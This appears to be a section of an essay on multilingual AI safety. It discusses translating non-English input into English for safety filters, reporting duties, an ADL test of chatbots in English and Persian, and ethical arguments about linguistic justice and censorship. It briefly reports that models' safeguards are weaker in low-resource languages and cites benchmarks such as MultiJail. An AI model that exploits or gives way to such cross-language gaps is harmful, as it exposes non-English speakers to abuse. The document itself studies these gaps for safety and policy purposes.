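The number of languages in a developer's safety tests does not show whether the developer is replacing English pivoting. A developer might report tests in 20 languages but run every one with a translator switched on.

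Claims about current models also need checking because the studies they cite may predate those models. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by saying that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs and conspiracy theories in Javanese but refuses to do so in English. They cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which appeared before OpenAI released GPT-5. They also cite it for a rise in GPT-4's harmful answers from 1 per cent in English to 35 per cent in low-resource languages. Those results may apply to GPT-4, but they are not evidence about GPT-5.

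### Duties to moderate and duties to report

Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation. They worry that governments could use the same systems for censorship, and that inaccurate filters make this worse. A requirement to moderate can push a company to install a filter in every language it serves, but does not necessarily make it show how well the filter works in each one. The cheapest way to comply may be to translate everything into English.

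Voluntary standards are more demanding, but companies can ignore them more easily. BSR and Human Rights Myanmar both judged Facebook by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and reduce foreseeable harm and take extra care in conflict zones. The principles would give a company good reason to test its safeguards in Burmese, but they do not legally require it to publish the results.

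In 2018 BSR recommended that Facebook publish a Myanmar version of its enforcement report. Eight years later, Human Rights Myanmar found that the company still reported enforcement figures only globally and had cut its reports from four a year to two. Facebook publishes more than some competitors, including Telegram, but outsiders still cannot use its reports to compare moderation in Myanmar with moderation in English-speaking countries.

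Language model developers could publish results by language before a law requires it. Researchers have begun to connect safety tests with legal rules. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes ML-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that covers 14 languages and has tests based on regional regulations. A regulator could use such a test to check a model in its own country's language, although a law covers only some of the harms that speakers care about.

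### Four chatbots in English and Persian

More recently, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested commercial chatbots in English and Persian for its report *Lost in Translation* (2026). Its researchers wrote eight questions about antisemitism and the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 they asked ChatGPT (GPT-5), Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 each question ten times in each language. ADL reports 800 responses, but this design would produce only 640.

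ADL found that every model answered better in English. One question asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". The Persian word is a common insult, and ADL included it because it is well known in Iran but might not be in the United States. When asked in English, Gemini consistently identified the word as antisemitic, but when asked in Persian, it usually discussed national interests and strategy instead.

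When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but in one Persian answer it said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what might happen if a war began.

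The method is better suited to showing broad differences than to measuring them. ADL gave no numerical scores. Its researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate the Persian answers into English, had GPT-4.1 summarise both sets as a starting point, and then read the answers themselves. A native speaker checked a random sample of only 20 responses. The evaluation therefore relied on an English pivot itself. Translation may have made some Persian answers sound weaker or stronger than they were, but it is unlikely to have removed 300 links or the name of a war.

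The headline of ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), goes further than the report's examples. Another of Grok's Persian answers said that the "puppet" phrase could be offensive and refer to old stereotypes about Jewish influence. The report supports the narrower claim that the chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian.

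ADL's test does not show why the Persian answers were worse. ADL suggests that Persian training data repeats antisemitic ideas more often than it challenges them, which is plausible for the "Jewlike" question. But ADL did not test this explanation, and the missing news and links may have a different cause, such as chatbots searching the web less often when a user writes in Persian. Weak safety training could also explain some of the results, but the test cannot distinguish it from the other explanations.

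The English half of the test also shows roughly what a chatbot would have written if an accurate translator had first turned each Persian question into English. On these eight questions, a full pivot would probably have given Persian speakers more current and better-sourced answers. It might even have helped with a local slur, if the translator had kept the literal word "Jewlike". If the translator had chosen an ordinary English insult because it sounded more natural, the model would have had nothing antisemitic to recognise.

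## The ethical arguments for and against relying on English

A better translator could avoid mistakes like turning the Persian word for "Jewlike" into an ordinary English insult, but it would not settle whether an American company's idea of antisemitism should apply to Persian speakers, or whether they should have a say in it. Experiments can't answer those questions, but they can reveal false premises in the arguments about them.

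### Language, norms and authority

Disputes about English pivoting tend to conflate three things that can vary separately: which language a system works in, whose norms it applies, and who decides on those norms. In the table, only the Facebook row describes what a particular company did.

| Arrangement | Working language | Norms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| English guard with the developer's policy | English | The developer's | The developer |
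| English guard with rules from a panel of Bengali speakers | English | The panel's | The panel, if the developer accepts its rules |
| Bengali model trained on translated English examples | Bengali | Those behind the English examples | Whoever wrote the examples |
| Facebook's Burmese-speaking reviewers | Burmese | Facebook's global rules | Facebook |
| Bengali model trained on a ministry's list of banned topics | Bengali | The ministry's | The government |

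Training in the user's language can still carry English norms. *IndoPref* (2025) points out that translated preference data often contains cultural mismatches. M-RewardBench uses prompts that were originally in English, even though people curated its annotations. Fluent Indonesian speakers wrote *IndoPref*'s 522 prompts, and the dataset contains 4,099 human comparisons of answers. But native writers may still apply English norms if a developer gives them an English rulebook. In the Singlish study by Lim and colleagues, Singaporeans wrote the requests but GPT-4o wrote the refusals.

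An English pipeline can apply local rules, but only for harms that somebody has thought to write down. Suppose a panel in Singapore tells the developer that "banana" is an ethnic insult when applied to a person. The developer can write that rule in English and give it to an English guard. The guard will apply it correctly as long as the translator keeps the word "banana" instead of replacing it with something more natural.

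Some evidence suggests that such instructions help. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often gave English-centred answers in other languages, but gave noticeably more local ones when the prompt stated the cultural context. The models had the local knowledge but often didn't use it unless prompted. The finding is about cultural knowledge in general, so it is unclear whether it extends to refusals.

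The language of a question also doesn't reliably show which country it is about. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, presents 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things that differ between countries, such as laws, dates and measurements, without naming the country. The language of such a question is a clue to the country, and a full pivot can remove it. Once a Bengali question about the legal age of marriage has been translated into English, the main model may have nothing to link it to Bangladesh. A native Bengali model would keep the clue, but it still couldn't tell whether the question was about Bangladesh or the Indian state of West Bengal, where the law is different.

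### Fluent Indonesian with American advice

Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes how a chatbot can write perfect Indonesian and still reason from foreign assumptions. His article *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI* appeared in the International Review of Modern Sociology, and The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026) presented his argument to readers in Indonesia. In one example, a friend asked ChatGPT about a family dispute, and it advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries.

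Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. In the account that Asia Times republished, he reports that their answers about *pendidikan*, the Indonesian word for education, centred on personal autonomy, critical thinking and jobs. The answers mostly left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has long stressed.

Barkin's best example is *malu*, which dictionaries give as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. When Barkin asked the models to define the word, they included this social meaning. When he used it in a scenario without asking for a definition, all three treated it as a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The correct definitions suggest that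 the models had the concept but failed to apply it, as Veselovsky and colleagues found more generally.

The study has limits as evidence. Barkin's accounts for general readers give no scores, number of questions or model versions, and he began the work shortly after ChatGPT came out, so some of the answers may be old. He attributes the pattern to English training data and to models reasoning in English, but his comparison of answers can't separate those causes. His remarks on Chinese models suggest that moving away from English would not be enough. When asked about a disagreement at work, these models tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, which an Indonesian user might find just as foreign.

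Barkin thinks chatbots are harder to resist than foreign films. Viewers in northern Nigeria knew that Bollywood films came from India, and they reinterpreted the stories through their own Islamic values. A chatbot that gives sympathetic advice in fluent Indonesian doesn't show where its assumptions come from, so users have less reason to question them.

This is a good reason for developers to worry about hidden norms, but local norms may not always protect the user better. A woman whose relatives control her money could be worse off with advice about preserving family harmony. She needs a system that understands what *malu* means to her without assuming she wants to defer to it.

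### Helping people now, and keeping up the pressure

The argument from urgency is that people already use chatbots in languages where safeguards are weak, and a pivot could protect some of them now, while good native data may take years. If it is wrong to withhold protection from people at risk because something better may arrive later, developers should use the pivot.

Critics of pivoting can't easily dismiss this, because their own plans involve waiting. Lucas and colleagues would begin with about 20 languages in which many people already use AI systems, and later move on to the informal varieties that website counts tend to miss. That order is sensible, but Kamba speakers would not benefit soon.

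The argument from urgency is weakest in assuming that a pivot protects people. A pivot may not do so if the main model is least safe in English, as Grok was on MultiJail, or if the translator is bad. Alternatives also don't always take years. Aziz and colleagues, for example, improved refusals in Llama with a few dozen machine-translated examples per language. Urgency justifies a pivot only until something better is ready, so it can't by itself show that a pivot should be permanent.

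Hasty translation can also do lasting damage. Global Voices (2026) describes how well-meaning people have filled websites in low-resource languages with machine translations they couldn't check, which developers then collected as training data. A full pivot produces more such text every day. If users publish it, later models may learn the translator's mistakes as normal Yoruba.

Opponents also argue that a workable patch makes companies complacent. In their view, companies build native safeguards because visible failures put them under pressure. A pivot hides some of those failures and lets a company present the language as covered, so the pressure drops and the company never builds the native safeguards. Lucas and colleagues expect teams to "rationally underinvest" in smaller languages unless multilingual safety is a core requirement, and the break-even calculations above support that expectation.

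The problem with this argument is that if a developer withholds a working pivot to keep up the pressure, Bengali speakers continue to receive dangerous answers so that other people may one day get a better system. That treats their exposure to harm as a bargaining tool, and few of them would agree to it.

The argument also assumes that developers already face pressure to make their models safe in other languages, which a pivot could reduce. This may be true of Hindi or Bengali, which have large markets and active newspapers. There may be hardly any pressure for a small language whose speakers never find out that a chatbot helped to defraud them. Even for the larger languages, nobody has measured whether a pivot reduces the pressure. The risk of complacency is real enough to justify conditions on a pivot, such as publishing results with it switched off, but not to justify refusing to use one.

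### The same rule and the same protection

Defenders of a common standard begin with harms that are equally serious everywhere, such as sexual abuse of children or help with building weapons. If a company applies one written policy in every language, it can't quietly give Bengali speakers a weaker one, and outsiders can check the company's conduct against a single text. The best tools for enforcing such a policy are in English, so pivoting through English seems to offer everyone the same minimum protection.

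According to the argument from equal protection, people who use a service on the same terms are owed the same level of protection. Even under the same rule, a pivot protects a Bengali speaker less than an English speaker, because her safety depends on both the English filter and a translator that makes its own mistakes. On this view, the company is treating her unfairly.

In the earlier invented example, the filter catches 90 per cent of general harms in English but only 85.5 per cent in Bengali, because the translator loses the meaning of one request in 20. A filter that relies on the pivot alone can't provide equal protection unless the translation is perfect, though adding a second check in Bengali could close the gap.

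But equality can't be the only aim, because a company could achieve it by making its English filter worse, which would help nobody. If the pivot catches 85.5 per cent of harmful requests and the only affordable native filter catches 70 per cent, most Bengali speakers would presumably choose the pivot, even though it leaves them 4.5 points behind English speakers. Equal protection is more convincing as an account of what the company owes them after it adopts the pivot.

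Lucas and colleagues base that debt partly on marketing, arguing that a company that sells a system as multilingual has made a promise about every language it covers. They want the company to publish each language's gap with English, including the worst gap, and to admit where it misses its own threshold. A company could avoid this duty by claiming to support few languages. Peppin and colleagues note that Mistral, a French developer, claims to support only a handful, yet speakers of many others rely on its models. The duty should therefore depend on which languages people actually use, at least where the company can see this.

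A common standard can also conflict with what words mean in each language. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that judgments sometimes differ between languages purely because their words for a concept differ. A model can then give the same verdict in every language, or follow the way speakers of each language use the concept, but not both. For example, a hypothetical rule might ban messages that shame children. A filter that treats the Indonesian word *malu* as "shame" may flag a grandmother who tells a boy to feel *malu* in front of his elders, although she is teaching him manners. If the filter follows Indonesian usage instead, it will let her message through but block its literal English translation.

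A shared minimum standard is still possible. Hatred of Jews can be a harm in every language even though only Persian speakers know how people use "Jewlike". But a company that wants a single standard still has to consult speakers of each language, because applying the standard requires local knowledge.

### Sharing the cost of a common language

The political philosopher Van Parijs (2011), in *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World*, welcomes the spread of English as a lingua franca, a language that people with different native languages use with one another. He argues that people need a common language to cooperate across borders, and that English is already becoming that language. Native English speakers benefit without having to learn anything, while everyone else has to learn English. He therefore considers the arrangement fair only if native speakers share the burden of that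 learning.

For Van Parijs, in *Tackling the Anglophones’ free ride*, the test of fair sharing is that each group's cost should be proportional to its benefit. For native English speakers (A) and learners of English (B), this means

cost to A / benefit to A = cost to B / benefit to B.

Suppose group A has *m* members and group B has *n*, and whenever a member of A and a member of B become able to talk to each other, both gain equally. Each group then gains *m* × *n* in total, so each should bear half the cost of learning, whatever their sizes. At present the learners bear nearly all of it.

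Under this principle, an English safeguard for AI would be acceptable if developers and English speakers bore their share of the burden, but often they don't. Users of languages that need more tokens pay more for worse service, and in Myanmar, local groups translated complaints into English for Facebook. A fairer company would cover the cost of translation and pay people who report failures in their own language.

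The comparison with a human lingua franca is limited, because Van Parijs was writing about people who learn English. Robichaud, a critic of his theory, explains that in it the main benefit of a common language, more than convenience, is that people in different countries can justify their claims to one another. This could make it politically possible to move wealth from rich to poor. A Bengali speaker whose chatbot works silently in English is spared the effort of learning the language, but she gains no access to that conversation.

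Sharing costs also leaves open the question of respect. In a later essay in *Linguistic Justice*, Van Parijs separates fair cooperation from equal opportunities and parity of esteem, and says that English meets these standards to very different degrees in different places, including former colonies. A translation subsidy may make cooperation fair while Bengali speakers still see their language treated only as text to be translated for an English-language judge. Van Parijs would let language groups claim a territory where only their language has public recognition, but this helps less for a group with no territory to claim. A reviewer in Times Higher Education criticised Van Parijs's 2011 book for its "rather arbitrary dismissal of the aspirations of smaller language groups".

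### English categories of harm

The decolonial argument of Lucas and colleagues concerns power more than cost. They claim that safety benchmarks and annotator instructions reflect Western law, corporate priorities and English-speaking culture, and that developers apply the resulting categories to everyone as though they were universal. Colonial governments did something similar when they suppressed local languages and treated European knowledge as the standard for all knowledge. Because a translation guardrail relies on the same categories for every judgement, Lucas and colleagues conclude that it is a form of "algorithmic coloniality", meaning that it reproduces a colonial hierarchy in software.

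Decolonial critics think relying on English can make a filter miss a caste slur and also mistake a question about Muslim religious practice for extremism. They add that a guard model that reads translations is judging "translationese", text with simplified grammar and odd word choices that no speaker wrote. They also think including more languages would not be enough, because decolonisation, as they use the word, means changing who defines the problems, the solutions and what counts as success.

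The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. Colonial states punished people for using their own languages, whereas a chatbot company usually offers a service that people can decline. That difference matters morally, though it shrinks if schools, banks and government offices start to depend on the same few models. The argument also tends to rely on equating English with Western norms, even though many Nigerians, Indians and Singaporeans use English as a language of their own. Lucas and colleagues' experiment on 50 English dialects is evidence that English speakers don't all get the same protection.

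The remaining objection is about authority. Even if a pivot caught every harm that Bengali speakers cared about, they would still have had no part in deciding what it should catch. Giving them a part in that decision would not necessarily produce different rules, since a community could review an English policy and adopt it. The people BSR consulted in Myanmar, for instance, worried more about how Facebook enforced its global rules than about the rules themselves.

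### Authority over one's own words

Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for the wrong of treating people unequally as sources of knowledge. It can happen when others discount what someone says, or when a society lacks the concepts a person needs to make an experience understood. In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) define bias in language technology as uneven performance between languages under similar test conditions. They trace it partly to researchers' use of development methods that disregard what language communities need.

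The loss of meaning in translation is clearest when English lacks an equivalent word. In parts of South India, a speaker may have to choose among 16 words for "cousin", depending on age, gender and side of the family, and the wrong choice can be rude. Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot that a relative humiliated her by using the wrong one. The English translation says only that he called her his cousin, which doesn't convey the humiliation.

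One can argue from cases like this that pivoting wrongs speakers even when the system reaches the right verdict. People have a claim to be treated as competent judges of what their own words mean. In a pivot, a translator determines that meaning and an English model evaluates the translation, usually without showing the speaker either step.

A defender of pivoting can reply that a native model would also interpret a user's words without consulting her. Speakers also can't decide in every case how their words should be understood, since a fraudster's telephone script doesn't become harmless because he calls it a joke. A user would have some authority if she could see how the system understood her and correct it. A pivot could make this easier in one respect, because the system can translate its English version back into her language and show her, whereas a native model's interpretation is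 encoded in activations she can't read. Few users would want to check every message, but the option would be valuable when the system refuses a request. Someone who speaks the language would still have to settle disputes.

Bella and colleagues favour collaborating with communities on equal terms, and apply this approach to lexical resources such as dictionaries. A dictionary made this way could record all 16 words for "cousin" and the offence caused by using the wrong one. A developer could use it with an English pipeline as easily as with a native model.

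### Communities, governments and minorities

Lucas and colleagues would let affected communities define local harms. To keep this from being used to justify too much blocking, they would measure false refusals against what each community considers legitimate. In their work in Nigeria, children and teachers raised concerns such as access to electricity and the future of farming, which shows that consultation can change more than a list of slurs.

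They also want communities to have the right to refuse. A community could allow research on its language but forbid commercial use, ask for a share of the benefits, and revise its consent later. Their example is Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. A refusal would affect pivoting as well as native training, since translation systems also need training data in the language. A developer that respected the refusal might have to offer poor service in that language or none.

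The hardest objection to setting safety standards locally is that governments may take control of them. If local standards replace a common one, the state will insist on setting them in many countries, and a filter that understands the local language well is what a censor needs. Keeping the standard in English, under a foreign company's control, at least gives the government less direct control over the filter.

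Lucas and colleagues cite a finding by Freedom House, an organisation that monitors political rights, that governments require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. They also warn that records of who discusses which subjects in which language would help a state track dissidents and minorities.

An English pipeline protects less against government censorship than this objection implies. A government can order a company to block a topic whatever language its filter works in, and the company may comply to keep operating in that country. Pivoting also leaves an English copy of every conversation, so an agency that obtained the records could more easily search many languages at once. Censors are restrained when companies follow a rule against enforcing certain demands and publish lists of the demands they do enforce. With such a rule, the shared minimum standard would protect lawful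 speech as well as forbid serious harms.

Even without government involvement, it would still be unclear who speaks for a community. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes two families of models for South-East Asian languages that appeared in December 2023. AI Singapore developed SEA-LION, and a research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba developed SeaLLM. Both covered Khmer and Lao, but having a regional developer doesn't automatically give speakers in Cambodia or Laos any control.

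A majority within one country can also define harm in ways that leave a minority unprotected. *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model calls the Korowai, a small people in Papua, "lawless" and the Sundanese, one of Indonesia's largest ethnic groups, "law-abiding". A panel of Indonesian speakers with no Korowai members might not notice anything wrong. In Myanmar, a panel of Burmese speakers that excluded the Rohingya could have decided that "kalar" was an ordinary word. The people a slur targets therefore need a place on the panel, even if they usually speak another language.
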